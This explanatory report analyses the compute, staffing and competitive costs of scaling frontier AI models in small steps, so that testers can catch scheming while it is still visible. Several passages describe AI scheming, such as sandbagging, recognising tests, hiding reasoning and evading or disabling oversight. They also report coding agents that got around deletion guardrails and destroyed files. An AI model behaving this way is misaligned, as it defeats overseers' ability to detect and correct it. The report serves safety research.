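# Compute and Competitive Costs of Scaling Frontier AI Models in Small Steps

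## What scaling in small steps means and why it was proposed

Scaling in small steps means that a developer raises an AI model's capability by a modest amount, tests the resulting model, and only then begins the next increase. In a large jump, the developer instead trains its next model with many times the computing power of the last one and tests only the result. The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Advocates of small steps worry mainly that such a model might covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend, and they hope to notice the first attempts while the model is still bad at it.

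### Making and testing a frontier model

The first stage of building a model is pre-training, in which a developer feeds a neural network a huge amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. The average error of these predictions is the loss. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent by fine-tuning it on examples of the wanted behaviour and by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. The developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities and, if satisfied with the results, releases it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, though more computing power in pre-training still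 helps.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a network of a given size, each token takes roughly the same number of operations, so training on twice as many tokens takes about twice the compute. Raw compute is a poor guide to how capable a model will be because better algorithms and data get more out of each operation. Effective compute corrects for this. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvement in training technique. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a run of 10^25 FLOP with that method counts as 2 × 10^25. Effective compute can't be measured directly, so Anthropic proposed to infer it from how capabilities scale, for example from the loss on a set of test data.

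The step ratio, r, is the factor by which effective compute grows from one tested model to the next. Suppose a developer wants a model with 64 times the effective compute of its current one. It can do this in one step (r = 64), three steps (r = 4), or six steps (r = 2). The models in between need not be products. Some may be checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through a training run, and others may be smaller models trained separately.

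Testers have to bring out the full ability of any intermediate model by prompting it well, giving it tools or fine-tuning it for the task. This is called elicitation, and a reassuring test result means little without it. Anthropic conceded in the same policy that nobody can yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do. It also warned that a checkpoint may look weaker than it is because it has not yet had post-training, and that a model trained to be harmless may refuse a task it could perform.

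### Scheming and the abilities it requires

Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by the testing organisation Apollo Research, requires that the system be misaligned, covert and strategic. This excludes a model that takes a harmful action by mistake or openly refuses an order. The definition is deliberately wider than the one in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which covers models that fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. The wider definition suits this subject better because a developer would want to know about covert behaviour that first appears when its own staff use the model.

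Scheming-relevant capabilities are the abilities a model would need in order to scheme, such as recognising a test, reasoning about its own situation, or acting unnoticed. Balesni and colleagues treat what they call scheming reasoning as central. A model capable of it can, when given a goal and a strong incentive, realise that someone with opposing aims has influence over whether it succeeds. It can then work out a response and carry it out, whether by temporarily playing along, by evading or disabling the oversight, or by trying to change the overseer's aims. A model might have all of these capabilities and no inclination to use them.

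They also grade the reasoning by how easily an overseer could spot it:

| Form | What an overseer would see |
|---|---|
| Visible | The model plans the deception in its output, where a human or a monitoring system can easily read it |
| Obfuscated | The reasoning is in the output but disguised, for instance in a code or in words with a private meaning |
| Hidden | Nothing, because the reasoning happens inside the network or on a scratchpad that nobody monitors |

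### The hope behind small steps

Suppose models begin to scheme visibly at effective compute V and can reliably hide their scheming only at a higher level, H. Between the two is a range, spanning a factor of H/V, in which a model schemes but can still be caught. A developer whose step ratio is no larger than H/V is certain to test at least one model in that range, while a developer who takes a 64-fold jump may go straight from a model that cannot scheme to one that conceals its schemes. The case for small steps therefore depends on whether H/V is comfortably above 1.

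There are some reasons to think so. *Monitoring for deceptive alignment*, a post that urges large laboratories to look for early deception in their models, points out that the space of possible deceivers is large and includes many incompetent ones. Some would take a bad gamble because they care only about the near future, some would reveal themselves in a simulation they mistook for the real world, and others would hide so poorly that simple tools for inspecting a network could detect them. The post presents this as only plausible, with less confidence than its claim that deception would be a grave problem.

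*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes what it calls approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. Its evidence includes the rarity of large discontinuous jumps in measures of technological progress generally. If the assumption holds, a small increase in inputs brings a small increase in general ability, and developers can find the flaws in their safety methods as they go. But scaling in small steps depends on a stronger assumption, because general ability could rise smoothly while one particular ability, such as hiding, arrived all at once. Small steps are also part of a wider strategy that an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog compares to bumpers in a bowling alley. In this strategy, developers build many largely independent ways of catching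 early signs of misalignment and correct course when one of them triggers.

### From regular tests to rolling thresholds

The proposal took shape in 2023. That August, Hillebrandt (2023) argued in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, a LessWrong forum post, that developers should test most often late in training, when a model's abilities are least known, rather than early or at steady or even lengthening intervals, as they were doing. Hillebrandt wanted the intervals to shrink exponentially once a run passed 10^22 FLOP, as the new model approached the level of the previous frontier model. A developer with a new algorithm or dataset should first try it with far less compute than the frontier model used, say 10^19 FLOP, and see how good the result already is. Training should stop automatically if the tests showed a sudden kink in ability, which might also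 mean that the model was sandbagging, that is, deliberately performing below its real level.

Anthropic's policy took effect about six weeks later. Developers train models in discrete sizes, so a developer who means to stop short of a dangerous level can overshoot it. To guard against this, Anthropic committed to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, with a safety margin somewhat wider than that interval. The policy mainly addressed catastrophic misuse and models that replicate on their own. It described scheming as a future complication, since a misaligned model might notice that it was being tested and hide its capabilities.

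Balesni and colleagues suggest testing models at regular intervals of general capability, so that a model which suddenly falls below the trend on a dangerous task stands out as possibly sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. If a change of architecture makes a new model's capability jump by more than the expected interval, they say the developer should fill the gap by testing additional models with varying amounts of compute. The comparison works only if capabilities follow a predictable trend and the models differ only in size and compute. Real product lines rarely meet the second condition, because developers usually change their data and methods between releases.

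A regulator could also set the steps for everyone. Under a system of rolling compute thresholds, companies would register their plans in advance, including the conditions under which they would halt a run. Each January the regulator would raise the maximum size of a training run. It would treat all models that arrived by the end of June as simultaneous and spend the rest of the year testing them. If no model passed, the regulator would delay the next increase. Nobody would gain by finishing in March instead of June, and safety researchers would have a year with each generation before the next arrived.

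One objection to this calendar is that the limit doesn't need to rise in annual leaps. The fixed period for training and testing removes the incentive to rush, and a regulator could keep that period while raising the limit slightly every week or month. Steps would then be almost continuous, and every model tested would be close to the ones the tests were designed for. But the regulator could no longer compare rival models side by side, and companies might hurry to launch before a slightly larger model made theirs obsolete.

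### How suddenly an ability can appear

How small the steps must be depends on how quickly abilities emerge as compute grows. The standard example in this debate is in-context learning, a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part, which lets a user teach it a task with a few examples in the prompt. SaferAI, an organisation that commented on OpenAI's safety framework, cited research by Olsson and others for the claim that this ability emerges fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It inferred that a model's risks might change over a threefold or smaller increase, and it preferred OpenAI's plan to test at every doubling to Anthropic's plan to test at every fourfold increase.

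In the research itself, the jump in ability spans a factor of two in compute, where SaferAI had given five. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 language models of up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), using snapshots saved during training. It measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction loss. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then stayed there. More than three quarters of the models' final ability to use context formed in that window, as did induction heads, small circuits that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Compute within a run is proportional to tokens, so it doubled over the same window.

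So the example is more worrying than SaferAI suggested. A tester who checked after every fourfold increase would have only about an even chance of seeing the ability half-formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that the abruptness is also visible only when researchers compare successive checkpoints from training.

But the example applies less directly to steps between frontier models than its use in the debate suggests. The window falls at about the same number of tokens whatever the size of the model, and for large models that is perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. Any two finished models in a series would therefore both have the ability, so a tester who compared only finished models would see no jump. The timing is also known only roughly for the larger models, because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each. They warn that dangerous behaviour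 could emerge just as abruptly, but it is less clear that scheming would. In-context learning seems to depend heavily on one simple mechanism, whereas scheming needs several abilities together, and these may well arrive at different times.

### The doubt that no step is small enough

The main objection to small steps is that the clumsy stage may not exist. A model that can work out why it should deceive its overseers can presumably also work out that it should not reveal this. If it reaches both conclusions at the same time, H/V is 1, and no step ratio helps, however close to 1. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more generally that developers cannot ensure that harmless precursors of a dangerous ability will appear before the ability does, and that even a better elicitation method might raise both at once.

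Scheming is also hard to detect. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* stresses that a scheming model can behave the same way as an honest one. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* adds that the most capable models will probably recognise more and more often that they are being evaluated, which makes the evaluations less useful. A test could therefore fall between V and H and still fail to detect scheming.

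The best reply is that a model may know it should hide something and still fail to hide it. If it can plan a complicated deception only by writing the plan out in readable language, it will expose the plan, whatever it has understood about its overseers. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues judged that frontier models were close to scheming in their reasoning, and so far only in a form that a dedicated overseer could easily see. Later reports are consistent with this. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes coding agents that got around guardrails against deleting files and destroyed important ones. Apollo Research reports that models sometimes hide capabilities that might be removed, or circumvent a constraint and lie about it.

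Given these cases, it is hard to argue that models are always fully competent at covert misbehaviour from the start. But the sample is biased, because misbehaviour that a model hid well would not have been reported. The evidence supports a clumsy stage for fairly mild misbehaviour, but it does not show how wide that stage is for the scheming that worries people most.

A developer that catches a deceptive model must still decide what to do with it. *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* is sceptical that a developer could train deception away, since the same training might only produce a better liar. On that view, early detection is valuable because it gives researchers a real example to study and gives the developer grounds to abandon the training method that produced it, though the developer must be willing to discard work.

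### Four kinds of cost

A developer that finds the argument for small steps persuasive, or thinks the risk is at least worth insuring against, uses more compute, staff effort and calendar time, and loses ground to its rivals. The compute goes into training intermediate models, post-training them and testing them. Staff effort is a separate item because elicitation takes skilled people, who would often otherwise be improving the next model. The developer loses calendar time whenever the next step has to wait for test results.

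These costs can vary independently. Training a small model alongside the main run uses compute but may not delay anything, while pausing further training for a month can cause a long delay but use almost no training compute. How much competitive position a developer loses depends on what other companies do in the meantime. If every leading developer pauses for the same month, all are delayed but none falls behind the others. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to a competitor that did not pause.

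## How step size sets the number of models and the extra compute

Compute is the easiest of these costs to calculate because the step ratio determines most of it. The formulas below follow from the definition of the step ratio and basic algebra, not from a published source, so a reader who doubts an assumption can substitute another value.

### The extra models and the compute to train them

A developer who raises effective compute by a factor G in equal steps of ratio r needs n = ln G / ln r steps, because n steps multiply compute by r^n. A 64-fold scale-up takes two steps at r = 8, three at r = 4, six at r = 2 and twelve at r = 1.41 (the square root of 2). The last step produces the model the developer wanted, so the other n − 1 models are extra. When the formula gives a fraction, the developer has to round up and use slightly smaller steps. Threefold steps would give n = 3.8 for the 64-fold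 scale-up, so the developer would take four steps of about 2.8 instead.

To find the cost of training every intermediate model separately, call the compute of the last run C. The model one step earlier took C/r, the one before that C/r², and so on down to the first intermediate model at C/r^(n−1). As a share of the last run, the extra compute is therefore

1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(n−1) = (1 − r^−(n−1)) / (r − 1)

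which approaches 1/(r − 1) as the number of steps grows. For the 64-fold example:

| Step ratio r | Extra models | Extra compute if each is a full run | Extra compute if each stop costs a tenth of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 31% | 3% |
| 2 | 5 | 97% | 10% |
| 1.41 | 11 | 236% | 24% |

The last column multiplies the total by b, the fraction of a full run's compute that each stop needs at that scale, here assumed to be 0.1. A value well below 1 is plausible when the intermediate model is a checkpoint from a run that the developer is doing anyway.

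The extra compute depends far more on the size of the steps than on the total scale-up. At r = 2, it is 97% of the last run for a 64-fold scale-up and 99.8% for a 1,024-fold one, because the models added by the larger scale-up are tiny compared with the last. With steps of 10%, a 64-fold scale-up needs 43 extra models, which together use nearly ten times as much compute as the last run.

The table assumes that every model in the series uses the same training methods. If methods improve along the way, raw compute, which the developer pays for, grows more slowly than effective compute, which the step ratio measures. Suppose the 64-fold increase in effective compute comes gradually from a factor of 4 in better algorithms and a factor of 16 in raw compute. At r = 2, each model then uses only about 1.6 times the raw compute of its predecessor, and the five intermediate models together use 153%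 of the last run's raw compute instead of 97%. A developer could avoid this increase by waiting until its methods had settled and then training the whole series with them, smallest first.

### Costs that grow with the model and costs that do not

Most of the extra compute goes into the last few intermediate models. At r = 2, the model just before the final one uses 50% as much compute as the final run, the one before that uses 25%, and the other three together use 22%. It is therefore hard to save much compute by taking small steps only near the end. A developer who applied Hillebrandt's shrinking intervals to separately trained models might take fourfold steps up to 16 times the starting compute, then double twice. This would require three extra models instead of five, but they would still use 81% as much compute as the final run. If the developer instead doubled up to 16 times the starting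 compute and then took one fourfold step, the extra models would use only 47%, but the large gap would fall between the most capable models, where missing a sign of scheming matters most.

Other costs are about the same at every stop, so they grow with the number of stops. Specialists may need as many weeks to elicit the abilities of a small model as of a large one, and a developer has to analyse the results each time. If this work costs 1% of the last run per stop, the 64-fold example adds 1% at r = 8, 2% at r = 4, 5% at r = 2 and 11% at r = 1.41. These amounts are small compared with a series of full training runs, but when stops are cheap, staff and testing can cost more than producing the model. With b = 0.1 and r = 2, the smallest intermediate model costs 0.3% of the last run to produce, and studying it costs three times as much. A developer therefore has good reason to skip the lowest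 stops if it is confident that models of that size can't scheme.

### What the extra runs would take from a research budget

Whether 97% of a final training run is a lot depends on how much compute a developer uses for other work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated this for OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports of documents shown to investors, the company spent $3 billion on training compute, plus $1 billion on research compute that it was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which gives $2 billion for research compute and a total of $5 billion for research and development (R&D). If the period were three years, the total would be $6 billion.

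Epoch AI compared this with the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. It excluded "derisking runs", experiments that prepare for a final run. The largest final run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about $390 million. If the errors in the three estimates are independent and roughly log-normal, there is an 80% chance that the run's true cost was between about $200 million and $750 million, or 4% to 15% of the R&D total.

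A result from one company in one year might have been a fluke, so *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending over a year with the models it released in a year starting one quarter later, since a developer pays for a model some months before it comes out. For each model, they divided the estimated FLOP, including post-training, by the FLOP a chip performs in an hour, which is its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation. They assumed low utilisation, at 15% to 35% for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning. They then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3. To account for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation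 50,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

Final runs took less than half of the money at all three companies. The two right-hand columns below show their results multiplied by the overheads for the 64-fold example, assuming every released model was the last in its own series of full training runs.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Extra at r = 4 | Extra at r = 2 |
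|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 3% | 9% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 4% | 12% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 7% | 22% |

A full series at r = 2 would have used roughly a tenth of OpenAI's research compute for a year. That estimate is probably too high, because the 9.6% covers several models and nobody proposes building a separate series for each minor update. A series for GPT-4.5 alone would have cost about $380 million, or 8%.

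MiniMax looks like an exception mainly because of its video models. Denain and Wu estimate that one video generator, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. They call this a lower bound because they removed Hailuo from the training costs but could not remove it from the R&D total. The lower figure is more relevant here because a developer worried about scheming would be unlikely to start with its video generator. Z.ai's true share may be lower than estimated, because its R&D figure covers fees paid to outside providers but omits the cost of hardware it owns. Denain and Wu stress that all three estimates have wide error bars.

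They also warn that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so chips do less work per dollar in research than in a final run. If OpenAI's experiments used its chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, the final runs would account for about 17.5% of the FLOP but 9.6% of the spending. For small steps, though, spending is the better measure of what the extra runs would displace, because a developer pays for a chip by the hour whether or not it is busy.

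Companies would train some of the intermediate models anyway. Denain and Wu list experiments at various scales and unreleased models among the uses of the rest of the R&D budget, and developers also release smaller models along the way. According to an external study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a 64-fold increase at that pace takes nearly three years. A company that released a model after every fourfold increase would already have two of the five intermediate models needed at r = 2, and the other three would together take 66% as much compute as the last run. That compute would be spread over the whole period. In the final year the company would need to add only the half-size model, which at OpenAI's 2024 share would take about 5% of that year's R&D compute.

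How much existing models reduce the extra compute is uncertain, because an existing model helps only if its method is close enough to the next model's and the developer is willing to test it properly. A small-scale research experiment with a new architecture may be useless as a preview. The half-size model takes the most compute of the intermediate models, and it is also the least likely to come out of research on smaller models.

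These shares are getting old, and budgets have grown a lot since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. At Anthropic, at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If final runs took a tenth of that, a full series at r = 2 would have cost up to about $570 million over the half-year.

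Nobody outside these companies can say whether a tenth is still right. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (April 2025) projected that a leading developer in 2027 would devote 35% of its compute to research experiments, 20% to generating synthetic data, and less than 35% to actual training runs. Final runs would then still use a minority of compute, but the forecast assumes very rapid progress. Developers may provide better data, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for public reporting.

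A cost of this size is small compared with the growth of compute budgets. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* calculates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and a budget growing at those rates gains 10% in about a month. The cost is larger compared with what the chips could otherwise earn. Anthropic's filing describes customer demand that exceeds the available compute, and in the first half of 2026 the company took in nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar of compute it used to serve customers. The next dollar would presumably earn less than the average, but a developer that is short of chips still gives up more than their rental price when it trains a model it will never sell.

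### Which compute the rules count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra obligations. Whether training extra models could push a developer over this threshold depends on what compute is counted, and the study for the Joint Research Centre found no scientific consensus on what to count.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the principle that developers in the EU should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts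 to make a model misbehave), and research that improves the model only through what people learn from it.

On this reading, the compute used to train a separate intermediate model would not count towards its successor's total if the developer tested the model and then set its weights aside. It would count if the developer built the next model from those weights. If the intermediate model produced private training data for its successor, the developer would have to count the compute used to generate that data. The developer could still leave out the compute used to train a parent model for distillation, in which a new model learns from an older one's outputs.

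Similarly, the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches, on the grounds that the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. It also suggests that when several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer should have to report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months.

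These conventions suit a developer that wants to take small steps, since the extra models don't bring the final one any closer to the threshold. But reported training compute doesn't show whether a developer took them. Two companies could report the same figure for a final model even if one had used twice as much compute in total. An outsider also wouldn't notice a small discrepancy, because the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, which is about the overhead of a full series at r = 4. A regulator that wanted to reward or require intermediate models would have to ask about them separately.

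### The chance that a test lands in the visible range

The benefit of smaller steps follows from the same logarithms. Let w be the ratio H/V, the width of the range in which a model schemes but can't yet hide it. On a logarithmic scale the tests are ln r apart and the visible range is ln w long. If the range is equally likely to begin anywhere between one test and the next, the chance that it contains a test is

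P = min(1, ln w / ln r)

With w = 2, a single 64-fold jump has a 17% chance of producing a model in the visible range. The chance rises to 33% at r = 8, 50% at r = 4 and 100% at r = 2. Other widths give very different results:

| Step ratio r | w = 1.41 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (one jump) | 8% | 17% | 33% |
| 8 | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
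| 1.41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As long as every test works, steps smaller than w therefore don't raise the chance of success. For w = 2, going from r = 4 to r = 2 doubles that chance and requires additional full training runs that use 66% as much compute as the final run. Going on to r = 1.41 uses another 139% without raising the chance further. The compute needed for certainty is about 1/(w − 1) final runs, which is one final run if w is 2 and ten if w is 1.1, so it rises steeply when the visible range is narrow.

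Nobody knows w, so a developer has to choose r by weighing several possible values. A developer that considered the three widths in the table equally likely would put its chances at 39% for r = 8, 58% for r = 4 and 83% for r = 2. It should then multiply these figures by the probability that a visible range exists. If that probability is 60%, r = 2 gives a 50% chance. Smaller steps still help, but no step ratio can raise the chance above 60%.

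Real tests also miss some dangerous abilities. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this by placing dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity and giving the tests a sensitivity at each level, which is the rate at which they detect an ability that is present. In one illustration, the scale ran from 0 to 10 and evaluators wanted to know when a model had passed 5. They found out half a unit late on average with sensitive tests, and 1.5 units late with tests a quarter as sensitive, which missed the crossing entirely in just under 10% of cases. That share rose to 40% when testing became sparse above level 6.

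These numbers are invented for illustration, and the testing model is too optimistic about scheming in one respect. In it, a dangerous ability stays detectable once an AI system has it, so a missed test usually means a late warning. But a system that has passed H can hide, and later tests may never catch what an earlier one missed. Bova and colleagues recognise that systems may have reasons to underperform, and list this as one cause of tests becoming less sensitive at higher levels of danger.

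Imperfect tests are a reason to take steps smaller than w. Suppose w = 2 and a test in the visible range catches scheming half the time. At r = 2 there is one such test, so the chance of detection is 50%. At r = 1.41 there are two, which raises the chance to 75% if their errors are independent. They may well not be, because a flaw in how testers prompt the first model would probably affect the second too. A developer would therefore often do better to stay at r = 2 and use the compute saved to improve the test.

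The formula also assumes that the developer knows how large its steps are. If it plans a doubling but the actual step is 30% larger, or 2.6-fold, the chance for w = 2 drops from 100% to 73%. Planning smaller steps as a safety margin solves this but takes more compute. Anthropic's policy allowed for such a margin in its fourfold interval.

A more serious problem is that w may not be stable. Bova and colleagues note that a dangerous ability could follow an S-shaped curve as general ability rises, and on the steep part a small increase in compute could carry a model across the whole visible range. The study for the Joint Research Centre reports that compute helps predict average performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on individual ones. Two models with the same effective compute but different data or post-training may therefore be on opposite sides of V or H.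 An evenly spaced series gives the stated odds only if the models are similar in everything except scale, which depends heavily on how the developer makes them.

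## Intermediate checkpoints compared with separately trained smaller models

A checkpoint from the main run is much cheaper than a separately trained smaller model, but the two differ even when trained with the same amount of compute. A checkpoint taken straight from a run also performs worse than it would after a little more training.

### Two models with the same compute

The training compute of a language model is roughly six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens it trains on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best balance between parameters and tokens, and concluded that developers should increase both in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

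Suppose a developer is training a model like Chinchilla and wants to test one with a quarter of its compute. The checkpoint a quarter of the way through training has all 70 billion parameters but has trained on only 350 billion tokens. A separate model with the same compute as that checkpoint and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would have 35 billion parameters and train on 700 billion tokens.

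An intermediate checkpoint has the final model's architecture and data, so it is a preview of the model the developer is building. But the developer can finish and test a separate smaller model before starting the larger run, when the plan is still easy to change. By the time the developer finds a problem in a checkpoint, it has already committed its chips and spent part of the compute.

### Why a raw checkpoint understates ability

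After each batch of text, the training software adjusts every weight to reduce the loss. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. A high rate speeds up early progress, but the weights keep overshooting the best values nearby. Developers therefore lower the rate towards the end of a run, and the loss falls as the weights settle.

For years, the standard way to lower the learning rate during training was the cosine schedule, in which the rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak to about 10% of that peak. The rate is still 87% of its peak a quarter of the way through such a run and 55% at the halfway point, so the weights in a checkpoint from the first half have had little chance to settle.

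Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with cosine learning-rate schedules up to five times longer than the training run. Performance clearly suffered when the schedule was more than 25% too long. A checkpoint from halfway through a cosine run is like a model whose schedule was twice as long as its run, so its loss isn't comparable with that of a finished model.

Reading losses midway through training runs with a fixed schedule may have misled the whole field. In 2020, Kaplan and others advised developers with ten times more compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this advice came partly from such readings, which made training on less data look worse than it was. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis and notes that developers of that period trained GPT-3 and Gopher on only one or two tokens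 per parameter.

Researchers disagree about whether learning-rate decay explains the discrepancy. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele et al., 2024) cites two studies which found that it does not, and that researchers could find the best ratio of tokens to parameters without lowering the learning rate at all. But models trained this way still performed below their potential. A raw checkpoint may therefore be good enough for comparing two designs but a poor guide to what either can do.

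Developers may also change the data in the last phase of training, for example by adding text chosen for particular tasks. A checkpoint from before that phase lacks whatever skills the new text would have taught it. Hägele and colleagues kept the same data mixture throughout training, so their results isolate the effect of the learning rate and do not measure this difference in skills.

### Cooling down a branch

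Their remedy is to hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and then lower it to zero in a short cooldown. Since the constant phase doesn't depend on the planned length of the run, a developer can copy any checkpoint, cool the copy down and test it. The main run continues from the original checkpoint, because raising the rate again on the cooled copy would cause spikes in the loss from which training recovers slowly.

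Hägele and colleagues found that this schedule works about as well as a cosine schedule of the right length. With a 124-million-parameter model, the cooldown overtook cosine when it lasted between 10% and 20% of training steps, and extending it beyond about 20% helped little. In a longer run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 steps, or 5%, almost matched cosine. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the average benchmark score was 46.2 with a cooldown and 46.3 with cosine. Their largest test, at eight billion parameters, was a single short run, so applying these percentages to a frontier model is an extrapolation.

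The cooldown's share of the run is the pre-training part of b, the fraction of a full run's compute that each stop adds. Hägele and colleagues' estimate of the savings supports this. They assume that the Chinchilla project trained four models of each size from scratch, on 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter, a total of 70. A single run to 25 tokens per parameter, with 10% cooldowns for the three shorter lengths, would take 29.5, or 42% as much. They estimate that the whole project would have needed 2.36 × 10^23 FLOP with this method instead of 5.59 × 10^23, which is also 42%.

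In the 64-fold example, a developer might cool down five branches from the final run, each with twice the compute of the one before. This would add 5% to the run's compute with 5% cooldowns and 19% with 20% cooldowns. The actual figure may lie in between, because the long run suggests that results depend partly on the absolute number of cooldown steps. If each branch needed a cooldown of either 5% of the full run or 20% of its own length, whichever was shorter, the five would add 14%. Training the same five models separately would add 97%.

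When the cooldown began, the loss dropped suddenly and some benchmark scores jumped, though others did not. Tests of a raw checkpoint may therefore miss an ability that a small amount of further training would bring out. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues moved the weights in a straight line from their values before the cooldown to their values after it, and the loss fell smoothly all the way. The checkpoint therefore seems to have already been on the slope of a valley, with the cooled model at the bottom. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reproduces the sudden drop in a mathematical bound for much simpler problems, which suggests that the drop is a general effect of lowering the learning rate.

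Instead of running cooldowns, a developer can average the weights of neighbouring checkpoints. This requires no extra training, and Hägele and colleagues found that it closed part of the gap to a cooled model. It also helps with older runs that used a cosine schedule, where the averaged checkpoints came close to the losses of shorter runs that had completed their schedules. But the remaining gap matters for a safety test, which aims to find out what the model can do at its best.

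In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a short learning-rate decay to finish training a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Its run had stopped at 3.9 trillion tokens on a cosine schedule meant for 5 trillion, and they lowered the learning rate over another 50 billion tokens, or 1.3% of the run. Such a short decay may have been enough only because the schedule had already brought the rate down to about a fifth of its peak.

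### A large undertrained model against a smaller finished one

Even after a cooldown, a checkpoint has more parameters and has trained on less data than a separate model trained with the same compute. Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, resembles a run stopped about 5% of the way to 20 training tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more data with about the same compute, scored over seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Such differences are one reason training compute is a crude proxy for capability, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes it.

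To estimate the difference for other checkpoints, one can use the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. By this formula, Gopher has the same loss as a 35-billion-parameter model trained on 700 billion tokens, which would take less than a third of Gopher's compute.

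The table applies the same comparison to cooled-down checkpoints from a run like Chinchilla's. For each checkpoint, it gives the share of the full run's compute that a separate model with 20 tokens per parameter would need to reach the same loss. The last column uses a simpler version of the formula, with both exponents set to 0.35, based on the analysis in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025).

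| Share of the run's compute used | Equivalent share, fitted formula | Equivalent share, equal exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 48% |
| 25% | 16% | 21% |
| 12.5% | 6% | 9% |
| 6.3% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

If effective compute is measured by loss, doubling the tokens in such a run more than doubles effective compute. The last doubling multiplies it by 2.1 to 2.4, and earlier ones multiply it by up to 2.9. A developer that wants effective compute to double at each step therefore has to place its branches closer together, or its tests may miss the range in which scheming is visible.

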